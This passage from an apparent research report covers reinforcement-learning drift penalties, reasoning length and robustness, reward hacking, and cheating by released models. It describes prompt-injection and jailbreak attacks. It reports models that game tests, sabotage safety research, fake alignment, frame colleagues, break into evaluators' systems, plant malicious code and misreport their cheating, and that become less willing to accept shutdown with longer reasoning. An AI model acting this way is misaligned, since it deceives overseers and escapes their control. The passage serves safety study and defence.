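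| Policy-based reasoning from another model | Reinforcement learning with a safety judge | Some harmful behaviour remained |
| Any of these | Long reinforcement learning on coding and agent tasks | No public controlled experiment |

Reinforcement learning on harmlessness is an easy test because it rewards the same behaviour the documents teach. Anthropic has used these methods in every production model since Opus 4.5, which scored 0% on the original dilemmas. That is some evidence that the benefit can survive full training, but Anthropic has not published results for a version of Opus 4.5 trained the same way without the lessons.

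Trouble is most likely when breaking a rule earns a reward. Suppose a model gets around an access restriction in 10% of its attempts at a task. It completes the task in 60% of those attempts, but in only 20% of the attempts in which it respects the restriction. Under the formula from Cho and colleagues' argument about RLVR, with a weak penalty for drifting from the starting model (β = 0.1), training multiplies the odds of breaking the rule by:

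exp[(0.6 − 0.2) / 0.1] ≈ 55

The model would then break the rule in 86% of attempts. If it had first learned values that cut the starting rate to 1%, the final rate would be 36%, and if they cut it to 0.1%, the final rate would be 5%. Good values at the start make a large difference here, but training still rewards the wrong thing, and a weaker penalty would raise all three final rates. The formula also covers only the task the model practises.

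Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack when its training tasks encourage it. They want developers to make the rewards themselves consistent with the constitution. *Load bearing sincerity on the motive reinforcement thesis*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, adds that a judge that rewards principled explanations could teach the model to put on a shallow show of virtue for the judge.

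To find out whether values survive reinforcement learning, a developer could take two copies of a base model and teach only one the reasons behind its rules. Both would then go through the same long reinforcement learning on coding and agent tasks, some of which reward breaking a rule. At several points during training, the developer would test both copies on ordinary work as well as staged dilemmas. Large developers have the models and training tasks to do this, but none has published such a comparison.

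## Does more thinking make a model harder to trick?

More thinking makes a model harder to trick when the model has a clear rule to follow and can read its input correctly. It helps much less when the rule is open to interpretation, and it often fails to correct a mistake built into the model's judgement. Its unusual advantage as a safety lever is that developers can increase it after training without knowing what attack to expect.

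The usual defence is adversarial training, which means training a model on examples of attacks. It works best against attacks that developers already know about, so new ones keep succeeding.

### OpenAI's first large study

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether longer reasoning could do better. They used o1-preview and o1-mini, OpenAI's first reasoning models, and did not train them against the attacks in the study. They varied only the amount of reasoning they requested and the attacker's effort.

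Many of the tasks had one right answer. In one group, the model had to solve a math problem and ignore a marked block of text that the attacker could fill with anything. The attacker won if the model answered 42, the right answer plus one, or seven times the right answer. In another group, the model looked up a fact on a web page where the researchers had planted instructions to output the word "COMPROMISED". This kind of attack is called prompt injection.

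On most of these tasks, the attacks' success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer, for any fixed amount of attacker effort. Sometimes it rose first, probably because a model that barely reasons can't carry out the attacker's instructions either. Attackers who could manipulate the model's internal inputs, which normally requires having the weights, still did well at the highest levels of reasoning in the study.

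Harmful requests were the main exception. An automated attacker had up to 25 attempts to reword each request, and it usually succeeded within a few, however long the model reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity. Once the attacker had removed the stated harmful purpose, the question often had a legitimate answer, such as a general account of how plagiarism happens, but the automatic grader still counted that answer as a successful attack. They compare the model to a judge, who may apply a clear law better with more time but can't fix a vague one. This explanation is plausible, but an answer can still help a user do harm even if the model broke no rule by giving it.

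Forty people also tried to make o1-preview break OpenAI's policies on subjects such as self-harm and extremism, without knowing how much reasoning it was using. They collected 20 successful prompts at each of five reasoning levels, then tried each prompt at the other levels.

| Reasoning level | Prompts from other levels that worked | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (least) | 36% | 11.0 |
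| 2 | 30% | 16.8 |
| 3 | 21% | 15.6 |
| 4 | 20% | 15.9 |
| 5 (most) | 19% | 22.6 |

The highest reasoning level roughly doubled the attacker's work. If the attempts were independent, the chance of success fell from about 9% per attempt to about 4%, which slows a persistent attacker but doesn't stop one. The middle column probably makes the higher levels look harder to trick than they are, because the prompts tried at level 1 had all tricked a model that reasoned more, while those tried at level 5 had all tricked a model that reasoned less.

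### Open models, and reasoning that an attacker can see

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They set a thinking budget, a target length for the chain of thought, of 100 to 16,000 tokens. If a model reached the budget, they made it answer at once. If it tried to finish early, they added the word "Wait" to keep it going.

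Alibaba's QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of injected instructions with the smallest thinking budget and about 75% with the largest. As the budget grew, its success rate at keeping a password secret rose from about 60% to 80%. Refusals of harmful requests hardly changed, and Qwen3-8B refused about 70% at every budget. Wu and colleagues note that their injection-test prompts told the model not to follow instructions in the data, so it had a clear rule to apply, as in most of OpenAI's successful tests.

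The gains reversed when the researchers counted forbidden content anywhere in the chain of thought as a failure. By that measure, one of DeepSeek's distilled models resisted about 90% of injected instructions with 100 tokens of reasoning and under 20% with 16,000. On harmful requests, the models' scores fell by 20–40%.

Wu and colleagues explain this with the same arithmetic as for repeated attempts, because each token is another chance to reveal something forbidden. If that chance is one in 10,000 per token, the chance of at least one leak is about 1% over 100 tokens and 80% over 16,000. Later reasoning can't undo a leak, so more tokens could only make things worse on this measure, and the result is informative only about how much worse.

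The harm from text that appears only in a model's reasoning depends on what the attacker wants. Wu and colleagues accept that an injected instruction in the reasoning does little harm if it doesn't affect the final answer. But a password or a set of dangerous instructions is just as useful to an attacker in the chain of thought as in the answer. A company can hide the reasoning of a model it runs itself, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can read all of it.

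Hiding the reasoning also doesn't make it safer for a model to use tools while it thinks, because an action can take effect before the model reconsiders. When Wu and colleagues let models write simulated tool calls in their reasoning, Microsoft's Phi-4 reasoning model resisted every attack with a budget of 100 tokens, but about 87% with a budget of 8,000. This evidence is preliminary because no real tools were connected. Hidden reasoning can also leak. In a public competition, people got each of OpenAI's two o1 models to reveal it at least ten times in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

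Prompt injection remains a problem for agents. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) planted malicious instructions in the files, web pages and program outputs that 19 models encountered during long computing tasks. On average, 19.6% of attacks succeeded, with rates from 3.2% to 41.9% across models. Models with higher scores on a test of general knowledge and reasoning were only slightly more resistant. They did not vary the thinking budget, so their results can't isolate its effect. The results do suggest that the near-zero success rates in OpenAI's simpler browsing test don't carry over to ordinary agent work.

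### Whether thinking changes the decision to refuse

One possible reason longer reasoning does so little for harmful requests is that whether the model will refuse is largely determined before it starts reasoning. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) trained a simple classifier to predict refusals from a model's internal activity at the first token of its reasoning. Across four open-weight models, the classifier gave a prompt the model went on to refuse a higher refusal score than one it answered 84–95% of the time.

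Many requests are obviously harmful or obviously fine, so an outcome that can be predicted early is not necessarily a fault. For this reason, Ri and colleagues also compared each model with its thinking on and off. The usual outcome stayed the same for 70–97% of prompts. Where it changed, three models became more willing to answer both harmful and harmless requests, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b refused more of both, so no model got better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Even when a chain of thought read like deliberation, most of that text came after the outcome was practically fixed. This matches the shallow refusals that Qi and colleagues found in ordinary chat models. Ri and colleagues' main tests covered only models of up to about 20 billion parameters.

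Thinking seems more useful when the model has to work out that a request is harmful. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tests requests whose harmful purpose becomes clear only when the model combines information from a long text. OpenAI's gpt-oss models gave safe answers more often when they reasoned more, though each increase in reasoning helped less than the one before. The effect can also depend on model size. In *SafeRBench* (2025), turning on thinking made the smallest Qwen3 model riskier and the mid-sized ones safer. It also made the largest, with 235 billion parameters, riskier because its unsafe answers were more practical.

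### What training has to supply first

Images were another exception in OpenAI's study. Changes to a picture that a person would barely notice can make a model name the wrong object. Pictures altered to fool a different company's model also fooled a version of o1 46% of the time, and still did so 39% of the time at the highest level of reasoning shown.

*Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) suggests an explanation called the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis, or RICH. Under this hypothesis, extra computation protects a model more when its training data resembles the components of the attacked input. A model can't follow a rule about a picture if an attacker has altered the picture in a way that leaves the model unable to tell what it shows. Training on altered pictures restores some of that ability, so longer reasoning can work from a more accurate reading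 of the picture. The hypothesis predicts that a model with such training will be harder to trick from the start and will gain more from extra computation.

To test this, the researchers used three related vision models that had received different amounts of training to resist altered images. An attack program changed a picture step by step until the model gave a particular wrong answer, such as calling a football a cube. As a defence, the researchers added a sentence to the prompt that described the picture correctly and instructed the model to trust the description over the picture. They increased computation by repeating the description up to five times.

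| Training against altered images | Steps to fool it, small alterations allowed | Steps to fool it, large alterations allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.7, rising to 7.0 with the defence | 6.2, rising to 7.4 |
| Light | 18.8, rising to 27.2 | 6.7, rising to 9.2 |
| Heavy | Not fooled within 100 steps | 25.4, rising to 63.2 |

When the attacker could make large changes to the picture, only the heavily trained model gained much from more thinking. The lightly trained model gained more when the attacker could make only smaller changes, as the hypothesis predicts.

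Repeating a sentence involves little thinking, so McDonald and colleagues also had models reason before naming the object in each of 200 altered pictures. Accuracy rose by 6.5 percentage points for the model with no special training, 9.5 for the lightly trained one and 11 for the heavily trained one. The researchers consider only the last two gains statistically significant, but with 200 pictures, the differences between the three gains could easily be due to chance.

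Results from a reasoning model with about 20 billion parameters give better support. Thousands of tokens of thought helped the model little until the researchers retrained the part that processes images. Given an altered picture of a weevil, a beetle with a long snout, the retrained model referred to the snout 28 times in its reasoning. The original model referred to it four times, concluded that the snout was absent and gave the wrong answer.

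If the hypothesis also holds for text, a developer can't substitute longer thinking for training against attacks, because the benefit of longer thinking depends on that training. Extending the hypothesis from pictures to text is a large step, though. The researchers could measure how far an attack had moved a picture from the original, but there is no comparably simple measure of how far an unfamiliar request is from everything a language model has read.

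### A Go program with a blind spot

Game-playing programs show what can happen when a system with flawed judgement gets far more time to think. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo combines a neural network with a tree search, much like AlphaGo Zero. The opponent practised against fixed copies of KataGo, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's own training. It loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo by luring it into forming a ring of stones that KataGo wrongly considers safe.

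| KataGo's search steps per move | Opponent's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The opponent also won 95.7% of games against a version of KataGo that searched 4,096 steps per move and had an added rule that blocked an earlier trick. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players with that much search. KataGo still lost most of its games when it searched ten million steps per move, which takes more than an hour on a good home computer.

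Search inherits the flaw because it relies on the network to judge the positions it reaches. Suppose each judgement contains a random error with standard deviation σ and a fixed error b that affects all similar positions. If the search averages N such judgements, the typical error is:

√(b² + σ²/N)

More search removes random errors but leaves a fixed error in place. If the fixed error is 30 percentage points and the random errors are 20, one judgement is typically off by 36 points. Averaging 100 judgements reduces this to 30.1 points, and averaging a million reduces it to 30.0.

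A real tree search can do worse than this average because it also chooses the moves that lead to the best-rated positions, which steers it towards positions the network overrates. It also spends little time on replies to which the network assigns a low probability. It can escape the error by searching far enough ahead to reach the capture, after which the network evaluates the board correctly. This probably explains why more search helped at all. In the games KataGo lost, its estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, and often fell only one move before the capture.

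A reasoning model that checks its answer with the same weights that produced it may have a similar problem. If it misclassifies a type of harmful request as harmless, it may repeat the mistake each time it checks. The comparison is loose because a chain of thought can bring in a written rule or new information, whereas KataGo's search always relies on the same network's evaluations.

### Attempts to remove the blind spot

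KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games from positions like those in the attack. The original opponent then almost never won, but after Wang and colleagues trained it further, it won 47% of games against the new version of KataGo at 4,096 steps.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two new ones. For the first new defence, KataGo and an attacker trained in turn for nine rounds. For the second, they built a Go program around a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the design of KataGo's network had caused the flaw. They trained new attackers against each defence.

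| Defence | New opponent's win rate | Defender's search steps per move |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from attack positions, December 2023 version | 91% | 512 |
| Practice from attack positions, May 2024 version | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, final attacker | 42% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, separate attacker | 81% | 512 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, same separate attacker | 4% | 4,096 |
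| Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

Most of the successful opponents exploited the same weakness with rings of different shapes. People handle all these variations easily, but KataGo apparently learned to recognise particular examples without learning the general idea.

Training did make search more useful. At 4,096 search steps, the original KataGo lost almost every game to its attacker, while the version with nine rounds of training lost only 4% of its games to the separate attacker. RICH would predict this, but the separate attacker may not have trained long enough against deeper search. The final attacker from the nine rounds still won 42% of games at 65,536 steps.

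Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack took little computation. During the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. But the defender has to deal with every variation, because the attacker needs only one that works. Go should also be an easy case for defense, since the rules are exact and the program is far better than any human in normal play.

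### When longer reasoning makes answers worse

Extra thinking can also introduce mistakes that a quick answer would avoid. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) gave models simple counting questions, such as how many fruits they had if they had an apple and an orange, and added irrelevant statements about probability. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right without reasoning, but its accuracy fell to about 85–90% as it reasoned longer. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 varied much less. On standard arithmetic tests, accuracy stayed high with longer reasoning.

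The researchers also asked models how they felt about being switched off. With more reasoning, the share of answers accepting shutdown fell from 60% to 47% for Claude Sonnet 4, rose from 72% to 76% for o3, and stayed at about 71–72% for DeepSeek-R1. Sonnet 4's longer answers often expressed both reluctance and doubt about whether that reluctance was real.

This is weak evidence that longer reasoning makes models dangerous. Gema and colleagues focused on this test because it showed a clear pattern, while most results on the other safety tests were flat or erratic. The test also measures multiple-choice answers about being switched off, not attempts to prevent it. The result does show that a model's stated attitudes can change considerably with its thinking budget.

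Giving a model a larger reasoning budget is different from seeing it produce an unusually long chain of thought. Gema and colleagues ranked five DeepSeek-R1 answers to each counting question by length. On the questions with the most distractions, accuracy fell from 70% for the shortest answers to 30% for the longest. This decline didn't appear when they set the budget themselves, so the long answers may have been a symptom of confusion. Zaremba and colleagues similarly found that asking for more reasoning generally made attacks less successful, but at nearly every level of requested reasoning, attacks succeeded more often when the model reasoned for unusually long than when it reasoned for a typical time. A developer could sensibly raise the budget and still treat an unusually long chain of thought as a warning sign.

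Unusually short reasoning can also be a warning sign. Zaremba and colleagues found that an attacker could get o1-mini to think less, which made it easier to trick. The same attack worked less well on o1-preview.

### Testing across thinking budgets

Different failures are worst at different reasoning budgets. Models were most likely to obey injected instructions when they reasoned least, while Sonnet 4 was least willing to be switched off when it reasoned most. Developers therefore need to test safety at several budgets, from no reasoning to the most a user can request. Each test should include harmless requests as well as harmful ones, because otherwise a model that refuses more of everything would look safer than it is. If users can see the reasoning or the model can use tools, the tests should also cover what the model writes and does before its final answer.

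Testing a model at several thinking budgets requires searching for new attacks at each one. In OpenAI's test with human attackers, only 19–36% of the prompts that succeeded at one budget also worked at a different one, so reusing old prompts would have made the model seem much safer than it was against someone looking for new ones.

Thorough testing at high search budgets takes a lot of compute. Wang and colleagues played 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 steps per move but only 50 at ten million. With so few games, the opponent's true win rate at the higher setting could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 84%.

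## What can developers control inside reinforcement learning?

During reinforcement learning, developers control which tasks the model practises, what earns a reward, how far the model may drift from its starting point, and when training stops. The tasks and rewards matter most. A model that can earn rewards by cheating often learns to cheat, and in some experiments it then misbehaves in situations unrelated to the tasks. Limiting drift slows this but doesn't reliably prevent it, and several published training recipes have dropped the limit.

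Leaving tasks out is the simplest of these controls. A developer who doesn't want a model to be good at breaking into computers can remove break-in exercises from its training. But the removals from Kimi K3.1 Pro suggest that ordinary tasks may teach much of the same skill. Task choice seems to work better against bad habits, because the model gets no practice at taking a shortcut if no task rewards it.

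### How the drift penalty works

Before training starts, the developer saves a copy of the model, called the reference model. Training then looks for the model π that makes this quantity as large as possible:

E[r(y)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

The first term is the average reward r over the model's answers y. The second is a penalty for drifting away from the reference model, and β sets its strength. The KL divergence, which Qi and colleagues used to compare models token by token, measures the drift, but here the sum covers whole answers. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the known solution. As in Cho and colleagues' argument about RLVR, it multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the reward:

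π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Reinforcement learning can make an answer common even if the reference model rarely gives it, but an answer with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero whatever the reward.

Suppose a certain kind of cheating always earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0. The penalty then allows training to multiply the odds of cheating by exp(1/β):

| Cheating rate before training | After training, β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
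|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 60% | 99.6% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.5% | 69% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in a million | 0.015% | 2.2% | 99.8% |
| Never | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The initial rate of cheating matters a great deal when the penalty is strong but hardly at all when it is weak. Halving the penalty coefficient β can raise the rate of cheating from 2% to nearly 100%.

The last row doesn't describe any real language model, because standard models give every answer a nonzero probability, as Dymetman (2026) notes in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*. But a very rare cheat may never appear among the model's attempts during training, in which case training can't reinforce it.

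Dymetman also explains that if a developer sets β to zero, every model that always passes the check scores equally well, including one that gives the same correct answer every time. With a small penalty, the ideal result is the reference model with its wrong answers removed and its correct answers in their original proportions. A real network can't match that ideal exactly, and Dymetman argues that lowering β then pushes it towards a few answers that pass reliably. This may be why Yue and colleagues found that models solved a narrower range of problems after RLVR.

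The penalty preserves the reference model's behaviour, good or bad, so it protects good behaviour only if the reference model already behaves well, and only on the prompts where training applies the penalty.

### Choosing the best of several answers

A developer can also improve answers without changing the weights, by having the reference model write n answers and keeping the one with the highest score. Beirami and colleagues prove that the resulting drift from the reference model is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, a formula many researchers had taken to be exact. For n = 100, this limit is about 3.6 nats, but if the model has only two possible answers and gives each half the time, the drift never exceeds 0.69 nats, however many answers the developer samples.

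Best-of-n sampling is also useful for safety because it can't make any behaviour more than n times as likely. The behaviour has to appear among the n answers before anyone can select it. If the reference model cheats once in 1,000 attempts, the best of 100 answers will be a cheat at most 9.5% of the time. Reinforcement learning with the same 3.6 nats of drift could raise the cheating rate to about 60% if all of the drift went towards that one behaviour. Two models equally far from the reference model can therefore carry very different risks.

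One drawback is that each question takes n times as much computation. The guarantee also weakens if the developer trains a new model to imitate the selected answers and then repeats the process from that model. Two rounds with n = 100 could make a behaviour up to 10,000 times as likely.

### Staying close to human play in Diplomacy

The clearest example of a drift penalty working as intended comes from the board game Diplomacy. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player who controls 18 wins. Each turn, they negotiate in private, then reveal their moves at once. Promises aren't binding, but a player without allies almost never wins.

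Self-play, the method behind AlphaGo Zero, works poorly here because the program can settle on habits that no human ally would expect. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021), Meta's researchers addressed this with a method called piKL. They trained a network to imitate human players, then had a search algorithm look for moves that maximise:

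expected score − λ · KL(π‖τ)

Here τ is the imitation network, and λ does the same job as β. With λ at 0.1, the program predicted human moves about as well as the imitation network did and scored 1.4 times as much as the network when playing against copies of it. With λ at 0.001, it scored about 5% more than search without a penalty and predicted human moves about 6% better. A mild penalty therefore did not reduce either measure, probably because several of the opponents' likely moves only make sense to a program that expects human play.

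In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) built the same penalty into reinforcement learning. Two variants of the resulting program, Diplodocus, played a version of the game without messages in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, and ranked first and third. DORA, which had learned from self-play without a penalty, ranked 32nd of 43. The margins of error were too wide to show that Diplodocus was better than the best people.

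In the same experiments, a program that started from the imitation network but then trained without a penalty drifted away from human play as training went on. This result matters more for language models than the previous one.

The penalty also allowed new strategies. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Meta's programs, recalls that Diplodocus repeatedly used strategies that experienced players avoid, such as playing Germany mainly as a naval power.

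Meta built Cicero for the full game, which includes negotiation (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, 2022). A planning module uses piKL to predict what each player will do, given the board and the conversation so far, and then chooses Cicero's own move. It penalizes departures from human play less in that choice than in its predictions of other players, so Cicero can avoid human habits that are poor play. A language model with 2.7 billion parameters, trained on messages from about 40,000 human games, then writes messages that fit the planned moves. Filters discard messages that are nonsensical, contradict the plan or would hurt Cicero's position.

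Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people, who didn't know that one of their opponents was a program. It averaged 25.8% of the points, while its opponents averaged 12.4%, and it ranked in the top 10% of players with more than one game.

This design gave up some advantages of secrecy and deceit. Because Cicero's messages followed its real plans, it risked telling a player which of their territories it was about to attack. The filters reduced such leaks but didn't end them. Cicero also planned its messages only around the current turn, without considering how they might affect a relationship later in the game. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reports that in two dozen more games with people, Cicero consistently outplayed them through strategy, but its difficulty with deception and persuasion limited its communication.

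Cicero's honesty was also limited because it revised its plan after every message. It could promise a move that it planned to make and then make a different one.

The penalty worked unusually well in Diplomacy because the reference was human play, which the designers wanted to preserve, and because getting along with people helped Cicero win. But a coding model's reference may already contain some cheating, and cheating wins on a badly designed task. The piKL penalty also acts during search, so a developer can adjust it without retraining, but if the weights are public, anyone can set it to zero.

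### How reward hacking spreads

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which examines how a model's wider behaviour changes when it learns to cheat on the kind of coding tasks Anthropic uses in real training. They told a model about ways to cheat, either in its prompt or through artificial documents added to its training text, then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks where those cheats worked. One cheat was to end the program before the tests ran, so that none could fail.

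The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. It reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious users, tried to sabotage safety research and pretended to be better aligned than it was. This was another case of emergent misalignment. The drift penalty has a gap here, because a developer who measures drift only on coding tasks may miss a change in how the model handles a company's email.

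The most reliable remedy that MacDiarmid and colleagues tested was inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable. The model still learned to cheat, but the cheating didn't lead to other misbehaviour, probably because cheating with permission doesn't teach a model to be the sort of system that breaks rules, the way cheating against instructions does.

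Two groups have repeated the experiment on open-weight models, with different results. Golechha, Black and Bloom, at the UK's AISI, used two Olmo 3 models and OpenAI's two gpt-oss models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026). When the prompt described the cheats but told the models not to use them, all four learned to cheat at most of the drift-penalty strengths tested, and they learned faster when the penalty was weaker.

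The misbehaviour that followed was uneven. In the worst runs with prompts alone, the models misbehaved in about 4–6% of tests on average. After training on documents about the cheats, one small Olmo model framed a colleague in 65% of attempts at one test, but misbehaved little in most of the others. The gpt-oss models never learned to cheat from documents alone, probably because they tried cheating too rarely for training to reinforce it.

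Golechha and colleagues also found that with a stronger drift penalty, the models more often wrote out an honest attempt at the problem in their chain of thought and then cheated anyway. The penalty may keep the reasoning similar to the reference model's while the reward changes what the model does. Golechha and colleagues compared only a few runs and don't claim to have shown that the penalty is the cause. If the effect is real, a developer who limits drift could make cheating harder to spot.

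In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) got clearer results with Llama-3.3-70B. They used 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, so cheating was the main way to earn a reward. They ran training four or five times per condition and scored the resulting models on a wide range of misbehaviour, including blackmail and framing a colleague. Misalignment rose as the models began to cheat, and it didn't rise in runs where they never learned to.

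They then compared several remedies:

- **Repairing the tasks.** When the researchers closed the loopholes, the model couldn't learn to cheat, and training produced much less misalignment.
- **Inoculation prompting.** Models that cheated with permission scored about the same for misalignment as models that had never cheated.
- **Documents that present cheating as acceptable.** Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model on about 56,000 artificial documents explaining that reward hacking helps developers to find flaws. The model came to agree, even under hostile questioning. After it learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than models without the documents.

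The last result was consistent across runs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the four runs with documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and the five without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened the model's existing association between cheating and bad behaviour. Other documents, which linked cheating to a particular style of ethical reasoning, did change the model in the intended way. It may therefore be easier to teach a model a new association than to undo an existing one.

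This is a warning about the approach in *Teaching Claude Why*, but not a direct test of it, because these documents excused bad behaviour, while Anthropic's encourage good behaviour, and Anthropic may train on far more text. Jose and Stastny also cite an OpenAI experiment in which the benefits of alignment documents often disappeared after further training, including training for reasoning.

The two replications of inoculation prompting had different results. Golechha and colleagues saw no clear benefit, and models with such prompts had some of the highest rates of misbehaviour in their study. But the study compared single runs of a 7-billion-parameter model that showed little misalignment to begin with, so there was little for the prompts to prevent. Jose and Stastny's evidence is stronger because it comes from repeated runs and a larger effect. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that two small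 Qwen models cheated almost every time with a permissive prompt during training, but almost never after the researchers removed it.

Inoculation is an odd safeguard because it accepts cheating in order to limit the damage. The model becomes skilled at cheating and avoids cheating only when the prompt doesn't invite it. Users also write prompts, and some may invite cheating by accident.

### Cheating by released models

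These experiments set out to produce cheating, but models that companies have trained for ordinary use also cheat. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) examined five of them on capture-the-flag challenges, the kind of hacking exercise that Wallace and colleagues used. AISI counted it as cheating when a model broke a rule or went outside the task to reach the goal. Nobody had prompted the models to do so. Another language model read through each run and flagged the attempts. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* and The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* give the rates, from 475 runs per model:

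| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The differences between OpenAI's three models could be due to chance. The true rates may also be higher, because the monitor missed some cases. Common methods included searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems that weren't the target and probing the evaluation software for the answer. In one case AISI had accidentally made a task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's systems.

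The models' accounts of their own behaviour were unreliable. When AISI asked them afterwards about their cheating, they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their chains of thought often didn't mention the cheating, and sometimes a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

More capable models didn't cheat more often. AISI infers that cheating depends heavily on how developers train a model, which is encouraging for anyone trying to reduce it. But the study looked only at finished models, so it doesn't show which part of training is responsible. Even at a steady rate, cheating can do more damage as models improve. In a later incident, AISI found that agents had taken unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs of one task. In the most serious case, an agent created fake identities to get malicious code into an open-source project.

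### What weakens as training runs grow

A longer run gives the model more chances to discover a cheat. Suppose a model tries a particular cheat once in 100,000 attempts. In a run with 8,000 attempts at tasks where the cheat works, it has an 8% chance of trying it at least once. In a run a hundred times as long, the chance is 99.97%. Once the cheat has earned a reward, training makes the model more likely to use it again. A loophole that did no harm in a small experiment can therefore matter in a large run.

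Drift penalties have meanwhile become weaker or disappeared in much of the published work:

- *Magistral* (2025), which describes reasoning models from the French company Mistral, reports removing the penalty entirely. Its reasons were that the model drifted a long way regardless, and that keeping a copy of the reference model used too much computation.
- *Aryabhata 2* (2026) dropped it because two copies of the model didn't fit in memory.
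- *ARMOR* (2026) calls the penalty the standard defence against over-optimisation, yet takes as its main point of comparison a popular algorithm, DAPO, that leaves it out.
- *Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps the penalty but periodically replaces the reference model with a newer version of the model in training.
- *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) also keeps it, and reports that different subjects benefit from different strengths.

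Replacing the reference model loosens the limit more than it may seem to. If training reaches the best solution each time, one replacement has the same effect as halving β, and nine the same effect as dividing it by ten. In the earlier table, a single replacement at β = 0.1 would raise the probability of the one-in-a-million cheat from 2.2% to 99.8%.

Some developers have a practical reason to keep a drift penalty, since training with rare rewards collapsed without one in *Target Policy Optimization* (2026). But that penalty measured drift from a recent snapshot of the model, which steadies each update without limiting how far the model moves over the whole run. A training recipe can therefore include a drift penalty that does almost nothing for safety. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish enough detail to show whether or how they use these penalties.

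Rewards become harder to get right as tasks become harder. Suppose passing the tests earns one point, cheating always passes, and a monitor cancels the point when it detects cheating. If an honest attempt succeeds 20% of the time, the monitor has to catch more than 80% of cheating before honest attempts earn more reward on average. If an honest attempt succeeds 2% of the time, the threshold rises to 98%. Subtracting a point for each detected cheat, instead of giving no reward, lowers these thresholds to 40% and 49%. Even then, any kind of cheating the monitor always misses still earns the full point, so training favours it.

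This arithmetic makes very hard tasks risky to include. Impossible tasks are worse, because training can then reward only cheating. A developer can screen for both by running the model on each task before training and reading the attempts that pass. Screening takes more work as the number of tasks grows, but it removes the incentive to cheat instead of trying to outweigh it.

Stopping training works best at the first signs of cheating. In Jose and Stastny's runs, misalignment rose while the model was learning to cheat, then levelled off once almost every attempt succeeded and GRPO had almost nothing left to learn from. Stopping at that point would have prevented little. A developer would do better to return to a version saved before the cheating began, repair the tasks and resume training. Waiting for the cheating to fade is riskier, because Golechha and colleagues saw some models almost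 completely stop earning rewards and then, with more training, learn to cheat again more robustly.

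## Which safeguards work at the moment of use?

Of the safeguards that act while someone is using a model, classifiers that screen requests and answers have the best evidence that they work. They make misuse slower and harder, though experts with enough time can usually get through. Reading a model's chain of thought can reveal plans that its actions don't, but this is becoming less reliable with newer models. Both safeguards require the developer to control the computers the model runs on, so the developer can't enforce them once someone downloads an open-weight model and runs it themselves.

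Most safeguards applied at the moment of use work the same way however the model gained an ability, because they act on the model's inputs and outputs. Instructions for a weapon contain the same dangerous steps whether the model memorised them, worked them out in a long chain of thought or found them with a browser. This is one reason Jerry Wei at Anthropic preferred classifiers to data filtering. A classifier still has to recognise the instructions as dangerous, which may be harder if a model's search turns up something new.

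### Classifiers on requests and answers

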